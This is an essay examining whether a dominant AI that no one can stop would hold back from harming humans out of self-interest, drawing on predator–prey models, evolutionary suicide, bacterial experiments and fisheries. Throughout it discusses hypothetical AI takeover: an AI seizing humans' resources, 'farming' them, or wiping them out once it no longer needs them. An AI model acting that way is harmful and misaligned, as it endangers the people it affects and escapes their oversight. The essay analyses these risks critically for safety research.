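# Does restraint toward weaker agents pay for a dominant AI?

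## The argument that harmful agents undermine themselves

A dominant AI is an artificial intelligence, or a group of copies acting as one, that no other agent can stop or punish. None exists today. Some people argue that a dominant AI would leave humans enough to live on even if it cared nothing for them. They reason that agents that harm others damage the environment they themselves live on, so a sensible selfish agent has reason to hold back. People who worry about a dominant AI usually fear that it would take the land, energy and materials humans live on unless it cared about them.

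Restraint means taking less from a weaker party, or harming it less, than one could. Biologists have long asked whether restraint benefits the stronger party in the case of predators and parasites. Economists have asked the same about fishing fleets and about rulers who can tax their subjects lightly or take everything they own. Since there is no dominant AI to observe, these cases are the best evidence on what a purely self-interested one should do.

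In its strongest form, the argument is that every agent lives on something, often something alive. An agent that takes from a living stock faster than the stock can replace itself (overexploitation) has less to live on each year. It must either learn to take less or die out when the stock is gone, so after a very long time only restrained agents remain. A dominant AI that lasts would therefore be restrained, whatever its goals and however little humans could do to resist it. The essay *Make Superintelligence Loving* offers a variant in which even a self-interested superintelligence gains from counting all life as part of itself, since varied life might survive a catastrophe that wiped out digital minds.

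Astronomers have argued for years over the same "disappear or learn restraint" reasoning about civilizations. In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) suggest that nobody has seen a galaxy-spanning civilization because exponential growth cannot last. Fast growers may collapse, and slow growers may persist unnoticed. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) objects that nobody has named a mechanism that makes every fast grower collapse for good. Hitting a limit might merely slow growth, and the fall of innumerable civilizations on Earth has not permanently stopped human expansion. The same objection applies to AI, because an agent can ruin one resource it depends on, suffer a setback, and move on to another without disappearing or learning restraint.

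### Restraint is neither altruism nor good treatment

Restraint, in the sense that matters for this argument, means accepting a smaller gain now for a larger one later, as a farmer does by keeping back seed corn. It differs from altruism, which means accepting a loss for someone else's benefit. An AI that valued humans for their own sake might well spare them, but out of altruism rather than self-interest. The distinction matters because self-interested restraint ends once it no longer benefits the agent.

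Even where restraint benefits the stronger party, it may do very little for the weaker one. Brennan-Marquez's *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* expects that an AI which found humans useful might "farm" them to some extent, and argues that this need not be a catastrophe, since domestication has freed Bengal cats from the constant search for food. Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* describes worse precedents among farmed animals. On shrimp farms, workers cut or crush the eyestalks of female shrimp, often while the animals are fully conscious, because the injury raises egg production. Stunning them first would cost only slightly more. Miller's other examples include factory farming and the sugar plantations of the Caribbean, which worked enslaved people to death at a terrible rate and lasted long after their cruelty was widely known, because they made money. In each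 case the stronger party had good reason to maintain the supply of animals or people, but that did not protect any individual. Showing that a dominant AI would leave humans alive therefore does not show that it would treat them well, and most of the evidence from nature bears only on survival.

### Selection and choice

Two different claims hide in the sentence "harmful agents disappear or learn restraint."

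In the selection version of the argument, harmful lineages die out and restrained ones remain, without anyone having to understand why. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) restates the biologist Richard Lewontin's standard conditions for natural selection: individuals in a population differ, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents. A more minimal form, which *Selection Principles for Gaia* (Arthur and Nicholson, 2019) calls selection by survival, does not require reproduction. If many different things exist at the start, the ones still around later will have traits that helped them last. The paper describes this as more or less a tautology and illustrates it with a simulation of 1,000 model ecosystems in which no new species could arise. The average population and diversity of the surviving ecosystems rose over time simply because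 the sparse ones went extinct and were no longer counted in the average.

In the choice version, an agent foresees the loss and holds back before it happens. This can apply to a single agent, such as a forest owner who can calculate the loss, and doesn't require a population or any deaths. The most developed form of the claim is in Thompson's *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), in which a patient AI with no rivals takes some but not all of what people produce.

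Evidence for one version does not necessarily support the other. If a parasite has evolved to be mild, then harsher strains left fewer descendants under the conditions it faced. But a planner in the parasite's position might have an option that no strain ever had, such as using up the host and investing the proceeds elsewhere. Conversely, a forest owner who replants shows foresight, but this is not evidence that careless lineages die out.

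The North Atlantic cod fishery shows another difference between the two versions. According to Miller, every fishing company and every country could see the danger, but each kept fishing because it expected the others to do so. This is a tragedy of the commons, in which users ruin a shared resource because each gains from taking more while all share the loss. A single owner of all the cod would have had a reason to hold back, since it could catch any remaining fish later. The absence of rivals therefore strengthens the choice version but weakens the selection version, which needs a range of competitors or variants for selection to act on. Anyone who applies both versions to the same AI is making opposite assumptions about whether it has competition.

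### One AI, one try

Natural selection cannot weed out reckless dominant AIs, because a dominant AI has no rivals of its kind, and its copies act as one, so they do not compete. Richard Dawkins and Stephen Jay Gould raised a similar objection to the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that life and the Earth together form a self-regulating system. They argued that natural selection could not have shaped such a system, because there is only one Earth and it has no daughter planets.

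Arthur's reply to Dawkins and Gould offers the best chance of a selection version that covers a single AI. Arthur argues that a single system can adapt if its features vary at random, some states last longer than others, and each state resembles the recent ones enough for improvements to build up. The illustration is a combination lock with 23 lettered wheels and one correct phrase. Spinning all the wheels afresh once a second would take around 10²⁵ years to hit the phrase, but keeping each correct letter as it turns up would reduce that to about ten minutes, even though there is only one lock and nothing reproduces.

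But a wrong guess does not destroy the lock. Arthur considers adding a further condition, that variations do not kill the system, and notes that mutations in a living individual usually fail it. If a dominant AI needs humans for something, wiping them out is a mistake, but it gets no second try and learns nothing usable from the loss. If it does not need humans, it loses nothing by wiping them out, so there is no pressure toward restraint. Trial and error could teach an AI to take fewer fish after a bad year, but it is much less suited to teaching it not to destroy something that exists only once.

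Arthur and Nicholson also model sequential selection, in which a system that ruins its environment collapses and a new one replaces it. When they restarted each extinct ecosystem with new species, the runs eventually reached stable combinations and restarts became rare. A process like this can produce lasting balance on a planet, but the weaker parties in the arrangements that failed along the way don't benefit from it.

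### Rönn's rooms

Kristian Rönn, an entrepreneur who once worked on catastrophic risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also observes that harmful agents can undermine themselves, but draws a pessimistic conclusion. *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Rönn's post summarizing part of the book *The Darwinian Trap* (2024), proposes that life contains the causes of its own destruction. Rönn adapts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of inventions to balls in an urn, most of them harmless and a few of them black and fatal. In Rönn's version, the balls are evolutionary innovations, and the black ones are "kamikaze" mutations, which help their carriers in the short run but lead to evolutionary suicide, in this case the extinction of all life. Worse, the draws may not be random, because competition for scarce resources can favor the more aggressive innovation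 each time.

The thought experiment has 10 billion sealed rooms, each with its own closed ecosystem and no knowledge of the others. In every generation one-sixth of the population is born with a kamikaze gene, which drives its carriers to consume so aggressively that they use up everything and die out. After 126 generations a single room still holds life. The figures work if one room in six dies each generation:

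$$10^{10} \times \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{126} \approx 1$$

On these numbers, the inhabitants of the last room still have a one in six chance of dying out in the next generation. They conclude that their world is stable because they have survived for more than a hundred generations. But they could only have found themselves in a room that had survived, so their record is almost no evidence of how common the gene is.

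This is survivorship bias, drawing conclusions from the cases that survived without seeing the ones that failed. Rönn's standard example is from the Second World War, when Allied analysts saw that returning bombers had most of their damage in the wings and tail and proposed to armor those parts. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that planes hit in the engine had not come back, so the armor should go where the returning planes had no holes.

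Survivorship bias affects nearly all the evidence about restraint from nature. A survey of living predators and parasites covers only those that have not yet destroyed their prey or hosts, so restraint would look common among them even if evolution seldom produced it. Laboratory populations are better evidence because an experimenter can also record the ones that die out.

I think luck explains less of life's long run on Earth than the rooms suggest, because ten times as many rooms would add only twelve or thirteen generations. Arthur makes the same point about planets: even with a trillion stars in the galaxy, pure chance is a poor explanation for anything as intricate as a self-regulating biosphere, so some mechanism is probably at work. Rönn concedes something similar when a commenter asks for the best argument against the hypothesis. If life is diverse enough, no single mutant can easily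 kill all of it, and the survivors settle into a new balance. Arthur and Nicholson's results fit this. When they let new species arise by mutation in their model, most of the 1,000 runs lasted to the end, and upheavals became rarer as diversity grew. A reserve of rare background species rebuilt each ecosystem. A world that a single AI had remade to suit itself might not have such a reserve.

One of Rönn's own examples is evidence against the optimistic argument, for reasons unrelated to bias. Around 2.4 billion years ago, cyanobacteria began to release oxygen, which was poisonous to many of the organisms then alive, and a mass extinction followed. The oxygen ruined the environment for their neighbors but not for the cyanobacteria, which benefited greatly and still exist today.

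### Another meaning of "self-undermining"

"Self-undermining" also has a technical sense that is easy to mistake for support for this argument. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that acting on the world as if nobody else will react is self-undermining. They call an AI "solipsistic" if its designers treated its surroundings, including other agents, as fixed. In their opening example, restaurant-booking AIs learn to make phantom reservations. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, pricing systems respond to demand that does not exist, and people go hungry outside half-empty restaurants.

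Their definition is exact. Let θ stand for the adjustable settings of the AI's policy, J_train for how well the policy scores on past data, and J_deploy for how well it does in the world once others have reacted to it. The policy is self-undermining at θ when

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{train}} \cdot \nabla_\theta J_{\text{deploy}} < 0$$

The small policy change that most improves the AI's score on past data makes its real performance worse if other agents respond strongly enough. A more exploitative policy benefits the AI while the others behave as before, but it also gives them a stronger motive to change their behavior in ways that hurt the AI, and this harm can outweigh the benefit.

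Here the AI loses a pattern it was exploiting because the people whose behavior formed the pattern are still there but now act differently. A predator that eats its last prey, by contrast, loses the prey itself. These two kinds of loss can call for opposite remedies. An agent that risks running out of victims has a reason to keep them alive, while an agent whose victims adapt has a reason either to back off or to stop them from adapting, which it could do by killing them or making them helpless.

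Trivedi and colleagues' result also requires that the others' responses hurt the AI's performance, which is harder to assume when the AI is dominant. They expect the problem to grow with capability, since deeper exploitation provokes stronger reactions. They doubt that an AI could avoid it by predicting those reactions, because people react to predictions as well as to actions. Financial markets are their main example, and a good one, but traders can take each other's money. Humans who face an AI that nobody can stop may react strongly without hurting it much. To hurt it, they would need responses that it could not simply override, such as producing less or hiding what they know.

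Trivedi and colleagues directly answer the selection version of the argument, which claims that competition will produce cooperative AIs without anyone's help. They reply that selection does this only where agents deal repeatedly with partners they can identify, where reputation and punishment work, and where selection acts before the damage accumulates. Elsewhere it produces arms races, exploitation, monopoly and collapse. A dominant AI is by definition beyond punishment, so it does not meet the second condition. They conclude, as the paper's title indicates, that such systems are unlikely to cooperate, and they give no reason to expect that an AI would learn restraint by suffering the consequences of its harmful behavior.

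### Five premises

For self-undermining to give a dominant AI a reason to spare humans, five things have to be true.

1. The AI depends on those it harms. Dependence means that the stronger party loses something it cannot get elsewhere if the weaker party disappears. When Brennan-Marquez compares humans to bees, which people have reason to protect because they pollinate, this is the premise at work.
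2. The loss falls on the agent that caused it. It did not for the cyanobacteria. In the cod fishery each company bore only a small part of the loss it caused.
3. The loss comes soon enough to count. An agent that cares little about the distant future, or that can grow its wealth faster elsewhere, may prefer a large haul today to a modest one forever.
4. No better use of the same resources exists. Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, points to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the automobile. Horses had not become any worse at pulling carts.
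5. The agent can foresee the loss and stop. Cod fishers managed the foreseeing. An AI that is blind to reactions against itself, as in the case Trivedi and colleagues describe, might not manage even that.

The choice version requires all five. The selection version doesn't require the fifth, but it does require a population of variants and enough time for the harmful ones to die before they displace the restrained ones or destroy everyone. In the selection version, "soon enough" in the third means soon relative to how fast the harmful variant spreads, regardless of how patient any agent is.

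The argument requires all of its premises to be true, so moderate confidence in each one gives only low confidence in the argument. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance and treated them as independent would put the chance that all are true at about 33%. This figure is only a rough guide because the premises are not really independent. In particular, the premise about dependence is closely tied to the one about the lack of a better use. If a premise fails, a dominant AI has one less reason not to harm others, but this does not show that it would harm anyone.

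Some of the premises can also be true at first and false later. An AI that runs on human-built power stations and human-made chips depends on people today but may not in thirty years. According to the argument, an AI that lasts will show restraint, but such an AI also has more time to find substitutes for whatever it needed from humans.

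## Whether natural selection makes predators spare their prey

A trait spreads whenever its carriers leave more offspring than their neighbors, even if the whole population would be worse off once everybody had it. In the extreme case, evolutionary suicide, selection favors a trait until it drives the population extinct. This contradicts a long-standing belief that adaptation makes a population more likely to survive, which Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004), in *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*, trace back to Darwin. Darwin wrote that natural selection "will never produce in a being anything injurious to itself". If the belief were true, the selection version of the self-undermining argument would need little further support, because a trait that ruined its carriers could never spread far enough to do so.

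### How selection can drive a population extinct

Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, model the case closest to overexploitation. Consumers live on a single resource, which might be a herd of prey. The resource has an Allee effect, meaning that its members do better in company (they find mates more easily, for instance), so it dies out if it becomes too sparse. The consumers differ from one another only in how intensively they harvest. When a new type with harvesting intensity $s'$ appears, its numbers grow at the rate

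$$r(s') = e s' N - m - \tilde{m} C$$

Here $N$ is the density of the resource, $C$ the density of consumers, $e$ the efficiency with which consumers turn food into offspring, $m$ their natural death rate, and $\tilde{m}$ the strength of extra deaths from competition among them. The new type is too rare at first to affect $N$ or $C$, so harvesting more always raises its growth rate, and it replaces the old type. Then a type that harvests even more replaces it in turn.

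In their worked example, the resource settles at a density of 1 if nobody harvests it and dies out if it falls below 0.125. At a harvesting intensity of 3, the resource settles at about 0.67 and the consumers at about 0.29. At an intensity of 4.28, the resource is down to about 0.29 and the consumers to about 0.17, so selection keeps raising the intensity even though this leaves fewer consumers. Just past that point, no steady state with both species remains, and both go extinct. The resource could still have recovered then, since 0.29 is well above 0.125, but only if the consumers had cut back sharply, and any consumer that did so would have lost out to the others.

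The slow decline would give an observer some warning. But when Parvinen and Dieckmann removed direct competition between consumers, both populations swung up and down instead, and raising harvesting intensity from 0.2234 to 0.2240 was enough to cause extinction. They list several things that can prevent this, including a drawback to harvesting, spatial structure, and close kinship among neighbors that seldom move away.

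The earliest example of evolutionary suicide involves a prey species that dies of caution. Matsuda and Abrams (1994), in *Timid Consumers*, let the prey's foraging effort evolve. An animal that forages more has more young but also exposes itself to more predators. Vitale and Kisdi (2018), in *Evolutionary suicide of prey*, write the model as an equation for the prey's density $n$:

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \left[B(c) - d - \delta n - \frac{c\beta p}{1 + c\beta h n}\right] n$$

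The birth rate $B(c)$ rises with foraging effort $c$, and $d + \delta n$ is the death rate from causes other than predation. The fraction is the death rate from predation by $p$ predators, which capture prey at rate $\beta$ and need time $h$ to eat and digest each catch.

When the risk from predators is high enough, selection favors prey that forage less. These prey are harder to catch, so fewer predators are busy digesting and more are searching. Each prey animal is then in more danger, and the population shrinks. The decline can speed up, because a smaller population keeps fewer predators busy and so leaves each animal in even more danger. If foraging effort falls below a certain level, the prey population has no steady state and crashes.

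The result depends on $p$ staying roughly fixed, as it would for a predator that mostly eats something else. If the predators lived on this prey alone, they would die off as it became scarce, and evolutionary suicide would be impossible. Vitale and Kisdi also show that the prey cannot drive themselves extinct by evolving to forage *more*. So in this model the animals that take less are the ones that die out, which counts against the expectation that selection removes the greedy and keeps the restrained.

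### Bacteria that destroyed their own populations

Experimenters have seen similar collapses in bacteria. The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* survives starvation by cooperating. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* (Schaal, Manhes and Velicer, 2024) explains that tens of thousands of cells gather into a structure in which a small minority become spores, while the rest die or remain ordinary cells. Some mutants, called cheaters, make few spores on their own but more than their share when mixed with cooperators, so they crowd out the cells they depend on.

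In *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, Fiegna and Velicer (2005) took nine natural spore-forming strains from distant places and starved them together in all 36 possible pairs. In most pairs at least one strain seriously harmed the other. In a majority both did, which lowered the total number of spores and sometimes wiped out the whole population. Their 2003 experiment comes closer to overexploitation. They mixed cheaters with cooperators and took the mixtures through several rounds of starvation and regrowth. Some cheaters became common without doing much damage, but others caused the whole population, including themselves, to collapse.

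Schaal and colleagues found that the advantage of cheating in this species mostly shrank or vanished when the bacteria had previously grown on scarce food. *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance* (2022) reports that cooperators that evolved separately from a cheater can resist it, which limits its spread between populations.

*Paenibacillus*, another soil bacterium, can wipe out its own population without any cheaters. It feeds on sugar and gives off acids. Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018), in *Ecological suicide in microbes*, grew it in a medium with 1% glucose and only a little buffer, a substance that counteracts changes in acidity. As the bacteria multiplied, the pH fell from neutral to about 4, which is too acidic for this species to survive. After 24 hours the researchers could find no living cells. The population survived with ten times as much buffer (100 millimolar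 phosphate instead of 10), so it was the acid that had killed the bacteria. At 26 millimolar, dense starting populations died out and sparse ones survived.

Cultures survived when something slowed their growth, whether less sugar or a moderate dose of an antibiotic, alcohol or salt. Restraint would therefore have benefited the bacteria greatly, but they showed none. Ratzke and colleagues suspect that selection is the reason, since a cell that burns sugar quickly outgrows one that holds back, and both are exposed to the same acid. They offer this as speculation, because they did not observe the trait evolving.

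They also looked for the same behavior in 119 strains from soil. Of the 21 strong pH-changers whose results they report, five died out at low buffer but grew at high buffer, four grew worse at low buffer, eleven showed little difference, and one grew better at low buffer. They conclude that ecological suicide is fairly common, but they had picked the strains most likely to show it. The five cases are about 4% of the 119 strains, though some of the untested strains might have added to the count. They also describe something like restraint that evolved in several species of *Burkholderia*. Cells release chemical signals that let them respond to crowding, and normal strains change their metabolism in time to avoid poisoning themselves, while mutants without the signals die.

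It is hard to say how often this happens in the wild. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* (2019) points out that evolutionary suicide occurs in many models but that empirical researchers have given it little attention. Nearly all species that ever lived have died out, usually for unknown reasons. The review *Evolutionary suicide* (2005) presents self-inflicted extinction as an alternative to the usual explanation, that the species could not adapt to a changed environment, but Parvinen and Dieckmann concede that the fossil record seldom shows which occurred. In the laboratory, *Paenibacillus* went from rapid growth to extinction within a day, which rules out the idea that an exploiter must go through a stage of learning restraint before it disappears.

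### The prudent predator

Many predators have nevertheless lived alongside their prey for a very long time. In the 1960s the ecologist Lawrence Slobodkin proposed that predators had evolved to be prudent, eating enough to sustain their own population but not so much that the prey collapsed. *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* (Gutiérrez Al-Khudhairy and Rossberg, 2022) traces the idea to field measurements of how efficiently energy passes up food chains. These efficiencies were close to the best that an experimenter could achieve by harvesting grazers in the laboratory, so wild predators seemed to harvest their prey about as well as a good manager would.

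John Maynard Smith and Montgomery Slatkin objected in 1973 that this required "the evolution of prudence by group selection", which they thought unlikely. If all the pike in a pond leave enough prey to breed, a pike that eats more than the others has more young, while every pike shares the resulting shortage. Its greedy descendants take over, and the prey population collapses. Restraint could win only if ponds of restrained pike outlasted ponds of greedy ones and sent out more colonists. Most biologists at the time doubted that this competition between groups could outweigh the faster competition within them, and the *Encyclopedia of Ecology* included a similar criticism more than thirty years later.

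Biologists have since softened the objection. They accept kin selection, in which a trait spreads because it helps relatives who share it, and theorists have shown that kin selection and group selection are mathematically equivalent where both apply. So saying that prudent predation needs group selection is no longer enough to dismiss it. But the prey that one predator spares must still mostly feed its own relatives, or others that also hold back, and in a well-mixed pond the greediest predators would eat it.

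### A narrow range of attack rates

Ecologists had a second reason to take prudence seriously, which is that predators and prey coexist so easily in nature and with such difficulty in models. The standard model is that of Michael Rosenzweig and Robert MacArthur. For prey density $x$ and predator density $y$, it has the form

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r x\left(1 - \frac{x}{K}\right) - \frac{a x y}{1 + a h x}$$

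$$\frac{dy}{dt} = \gamma\,\frac{a x y}{1 + a h x} - d y$$

Without predators, the prey grow at rate $r$ when rare and level off at a carrying capacity $K$. The attack rate $a$ measures how quickly a searching predator catches prey, and $h$ is the time it spends handling each catch. A predator catches nothing while handling prey, so it can catch at most $1/h$ prey per unit of time, however many prey there are. Predators turn what they eat into new predators with efficiency $\gamma$ and die at rate $d$.

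Berardo and Geritz (2021), in *Coevolution of the Reckless Prey and the Patient Predator*, set out the conditions for the two species to coexist. Predators can sustain themselves only if their attack rate exceeds

$$a_{\min} = \frac{d}{K(\gamma - d h)}$$

If they attack much faster than this, the steady state becomes unstable. The predators eat the prey down, starve, and let the prey recover, over and over. Gutiérrez Al-Khudhairy and Rossberg express the upper limit in a convenient form. Let $\tau$ be the share of its time that a predator spends handling prey at the steady state, which works out at $dh/\gamma$. Coexistence without cycles then requires

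$$a_{\min} < a < \left(1 + \frac{1}{\tau}\right) a_{\min}$$

A predator that spends a tenth of its time handling prey can have an attack rate at most 11 times the minimum. For one that spends half its time handling prey, the limit is three times the minimum. Above the limit, the low points of the prey's population cycle fall exponentially as the attack rate rises, so any real prey population soon dies out and the predators starve. Predators vary so much in how they hunt, and prey in how they hide and how common they are, that by chance alone they should be mismatched by far more than a factor of 100. Something must be keeping real attack rates within the narrow range.

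Natural selection in a single well-mixed population favors predators that take more prey. A predator with a higher attack rate catches more at any density of prey, so its descendants take over and the attack rate keeps rising. Many modelers avoid this by assuming a physical limit. For example, *Spatial eco-evolutionary feedbacks mediate coexistence in prey-predator systems* (Colombo, Martínez-García and colleagues, 2019) lets predators evolve how far away they can detect prey, but assumes that those with a longer range attack less efficiently. If the prey are spread evenly, predators catch the most at an intermediate range, so selection doesn't favor a longer one. Limits of this kind may well save prey in nature, but they aren't restraint, because the predator still takes as much as it can.

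Another suggestion was that prey evolve faster than predators. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that this should happen because the prey is running for its life and the predator only for its dinner. Gutiérrez Al-Khudhairy and Rossberg reply that, in food-web studies, the traits that determine which species can eat which have consistently changed more slowly in prey than in their consumers.

### Separate patches

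Experiments had the same difficulty as the models. In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause put *Didinium*, a single-celled predator, into test tubes with its prey, *Paramecium*. The predators ate all the prey and then starved. When Gause gave the prey a refuge in some sediment, the predators starved anyway and the prey multiplied. Both species lasted only when Gause kept adding a few of each.

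In 1958 the American entomologist Carl Huffaker kept a predator and its prey alive together without adding new animals. He used a mite that feeds on oranges and a predatory mite that feeds on it. In simple layouts the predators found all the prey and then died out. Huffaker then spread the oranges over a larger area, put barriers of petroleum jelly in the predators' way, and set up small posts from which the prey could launch themselves on strands of silk. With these changes, the two species lasted through three cycles of growth and collapse. The predators still wiped out the prey on one orange after another, but both species survived because the prey kept reaching oranges that the predators had not yet found. The survival of prey is therefore poor evidence that predators show restraint.

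Later theorists let the predators in such a landscape evolve. Within each patch, predators that attack faster still outbreed the others. But a patch full of them soon loses its prey and then its predators, and sends out few migrants before it does. A patch of slower attackers lasts longer and sends out more migrants, which refill the empty patches once prey have returned. Gutiérrez Al-Khudhairy and Rossberg cite eight such studies, from Michael Gilpin's in 1975 to one from 2013, and in all of them the attack rate settled at a level that let both species survive. Predators in the models still die out if they attack too fast or too slowly for the rate at which they move between patches, but evolution tends to bring their attack rate into the range where they survive. Experiments with viruses that infect bacteria or moths have since tested the effect of limited movement on living populations.

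These models are evidence against the claim that restraint can hardly ever evolve by group selection. They are less convincing as an account of nature, because they predict that each patch goes through extreme cycles of boom and bust. Field ecologists have found only a few pairs of species with such cycles, and they tend to report them as unusual.

### Predators with several kinds of prey

Gutiérrez Al-Khudhairy and Rossberg trace the mismatch to the assumption that each predator eats only one kind of prey. Most eat several. Their own model follows one patch in a large landscape, where $B_j$ is the biomass of prey species $j$ and $C_k$ that of consumer species $k$:

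$$\frac{dB_j}{dt} = \left[r\left(1 - \frac{B_j}{K}\right) - \sum_k a_{jk} C_k\right] B_j$$

$$\frac{dC_k}{dt} = \left[\varepsilon \sum_j a_{jk} B_j - \rho\right] C_k$$

Each consumer has its own attack rate $a_{jk}$ on each kind of prey. It converts food into biomass with efficiency $\varepsilon$ and loses biomass at rate $\rho$ through respiration and death.

A simulation starts with 20 prey species and 10 consumer species. At each step, a new prey or consumer species arrives in the patch from elsewhere in the landscape, and any species whose population becomes too small disappears. A new consumer inherits its general level of aggression (its base attack rate) from a consumer already in the patch, with a random mutation, and the model puts no cap on this level. The new consumer's attack rates on particular prey vary so widely around it that the consumer usually relies on just a few prey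 species.

After 200,000 steps the patch held a fairly steady average of about 260 prey species and 147 consumers. Base attack rates always settled at the same level, even when the starting values differed by a factor of 100. The researchers judged how prudent this level is by the basic reproduction number, roughly the number of offspring an individual would have over its lifetime if its species were still rare and had no competitors. This number must exceed 1 for the species to persist. It averaged about 17 for new consumers, or about 7 in a simplified version of the model. The researchers describe this as greater but not much greater than 1. That description fits 17 only loosely, though 17 is still small compared with the spread they would expect from chance.

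An aggressive consumer does well at first, because it can find enough food almost anywhere. Its numbers grow, and it wipes out its best prey. A predator with only one kind of prey would then starve, but this one lives on the less suitable species that remain. Those species also helped cause the loss, because they kept the consumer numerous while its best prey declined. The consumer can now reproduce no faster than a milder one could, but it still competes heavily with other species for the remaining food. It may survive this way for a long time, until a new competitor, a disease or some other disturbance wipes it out. Someone who saw only the end would blame the disturbance, although the consumer was harmed much earlier by the loss of its best prey.

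Aggression therefore makes it easier to colonize new patches but shortens a population's stay in each one. The colonization benefit levels off, because a consumer that can already invade nearly anywhere gains little from more aggression, but the stays keep getting shorter. This result holds even when individual cheaters outcompete milder members of their own species during an invasion. Biologists use a similar trade-off to explain why some diseases stay mild, since a strain that spreads faster also kills its host sooner.

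The model also needs a downward bias in mutations. About one mutation in five raises the base attack rate and the rest lower it, which is a reasonable assumption because random changes to a complex hunting apparatus usually make it worse. Without that bias, selection would push aggression so high that prey diversity declined and every consumer eventually died out. Much of the restraint in this model therefore comes from the steady decay of hunting ability, which selection only partly counteracts. An agent that could inspect and repair its own abilities would not drift toward weakness in this way.

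As field evidence, the researchers offer four invasive species that boomed, depleted their food and later declined:

- The comb jelly *Mnemiopsis* broke out in the Black Sea in 1989 and contributed to a collapse in anchovies. Its numbers fell about fivefold over the next three years. They fell sharply again in 1999, after *Beroe*, a jelly that eats almost nothing else, had arrived.
- Lionfish spread through the Bahamas and the Gulf of Mexico. On 64 Bahamian reefs where nobody fished for them, their numbers rose by about 71% a year, stayed level for between two and more than seven years, and then in some places fell by up to 99%. In the northern Gulf they dropped by as much as 79% between 2017 and 2019. A skin disease had peaked in 2017, but the decline continued after that.
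- People introduced North American signal crayfish into 44 Swedish lakes. In 41% of them the population collapsed after an average of 10.8 years and did not recover. The biologists who studied the lakes ruled out eels and crayfish plague, and thought overexploitation of food the likely cause.
- Argentine ants had disappeared from 40% of 150 sites in New Zealand, typically after 10 to 18 years. Other ants recovered once they were gone.

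All four cases fit the predicted delay between the damage and the decline. However, the theory's proponents selected these cases, and they say it would take a careful meta-analysis to show how common the pattern is. Most of the crayfish and ant populations had not vanished, and the arrival of a specialist predator is a good enough explanation for what happened to the comb jelly in 1999. The four cases show aggressive populations failing, but none shows a population becoming milder, which the theory also requires.

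The evidence for actual restraint is more indirect. Fisheries scientists measure a stock's "steepness", which is the number of young fish that mature each year when the breeding stock is at 20% of its unfished size, divided by the number when nobody fishes. Steepness tends to cluster around 0.8 in very different stocks. Gutiérrez Al-Khudhairy and Rossberg connect this clustering to a natural ceiling on the reproduction number, and say that nobody had explained it before. They also note that animals in the open ocean clear food from the water barely fast enough to survive. Water fleas in lakes and ponds, where food is more plentiful, clear it at about a tenth of the rate of their marine counterparts, the copepods. This is what we would expect if each had evolved to take only what it needed. But food in the sea is often scarcer on average than the animals' calculated minimum, so they should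 be starving. The usual explanation is that they find denser patches of food.

Rival explanations have not been ruled out. Predators often catch less when many others are around, and this can protect prey without any evolved limit on attack rates, although one would then have to explain why predators hold back around others. Some biologists think physics and physiology set attack rates directly. The supporting observations also come from different ecosystems, so nobody has yet seen the whole chain, from aggression through the loss of prey to the spread of milder predators, in a single place. The mechanism disappears if predators forage optimally, always choosing whatever food yields the most at the moment. Real animals seldom manage that, but a highly capable AI might come close.

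### What a single worldwide AI lacks

In all of these models, restraint can evolve only if predators live in many separate populations, some greedier than others. The greedy populations must fail more often, and colonists from the milder ones must replace them. The prey must also be able to come back, as other ants could at the New Zealand sites because they had survived nearby. A dominant AI has no milder rivals to replace it, and if it used up a resource everywhere, there would be none left from which the resource could recover.

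Such an AI could imitate the process deliberately by managing regions differently, watching which held up best, and copying the policy that worked. But it would have reason to do this only while it expected to keep needing the resource.

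## Spatial structure and who bears the cost of overexploitation

A parasite that infects and kills quickly soon uses up the hosts around it. If it can spread only to near neighbors, its offspring land among hosts that are already infected or dead, and the strain itself bears the loss. If its offspring can travel anywhere, they find fresh hosts elsewhere, and whichever parasites remain behind bear most of the loss. How far the offspring spread therefore affects one premise of the self-undermining argument, that the loss falls on the agent that caused it.

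Viruses are convenient for testing this because an experimenter can put them through about 20 generations in a few days and control how far they move. Virulence is the harm a parasite does to its host, which biologists usually measure as added host mortality. According to *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of theory and experiments, most theorists expect virulence to be lower where movement is restricted than where populations are well connected.

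### Why local spread can favor milder parasites

*Adaptation and the evolution of parasite virulence in a connected world* (Wild, Gardner and West, 2009) works out what a single parasite loses by spreading faster. In its model, hosts live in a very large number of small patches. A fraction $d$ of new infections land in other patches chosen at random, and the rest stay in the same patch. One assumption is that a parasite can spread faster only by shortening its host's life.

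Take a patch with $k$ uninfected and $l$ infected hosts. A parasite that becomes slightly more virulent there spreads faster but loses its host sooner. It also crowds its own patch, at a cost proportional to

$$\beta'(z)\,(1-d)\,k\,\big[v(k,l)-v(k-1,\,l+1)\big]\,\big[1+r(l-1)\big]$$

Here $z$ is virulence and $\beta'(z)$ is the extra transmission from a small increase in virulence. The value $v(k,l)$ is the long-run genetic contribution of a parasite in such a patch, so the first square bracket is what a parasite loses when one more local host becomes infected. The last bracket counts the parasites that bear this loss. The 1 is the parasite itself, and $r(l-1)$ is the other parasites in the patch, weighted by their relatedness to it, from $r = 0$ for strangers to $r = 1$ for identical copies.

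This loss is zero if every new infection leaves the patch ($d = 1$) and large if few leave. In that case, the neighbors are also more likely to be relatives, which makes the loss larger still. Biologists call the part that falls on the parasite "self-shading", and Wild and colleagues call the part that falls on its relatives "kin shading". They identify another reason for mildness. A parasite that cannot spread far gains less from having many offspring, because offspring that stay in the patch are worth less than those that reach a patch with fewer parasites.

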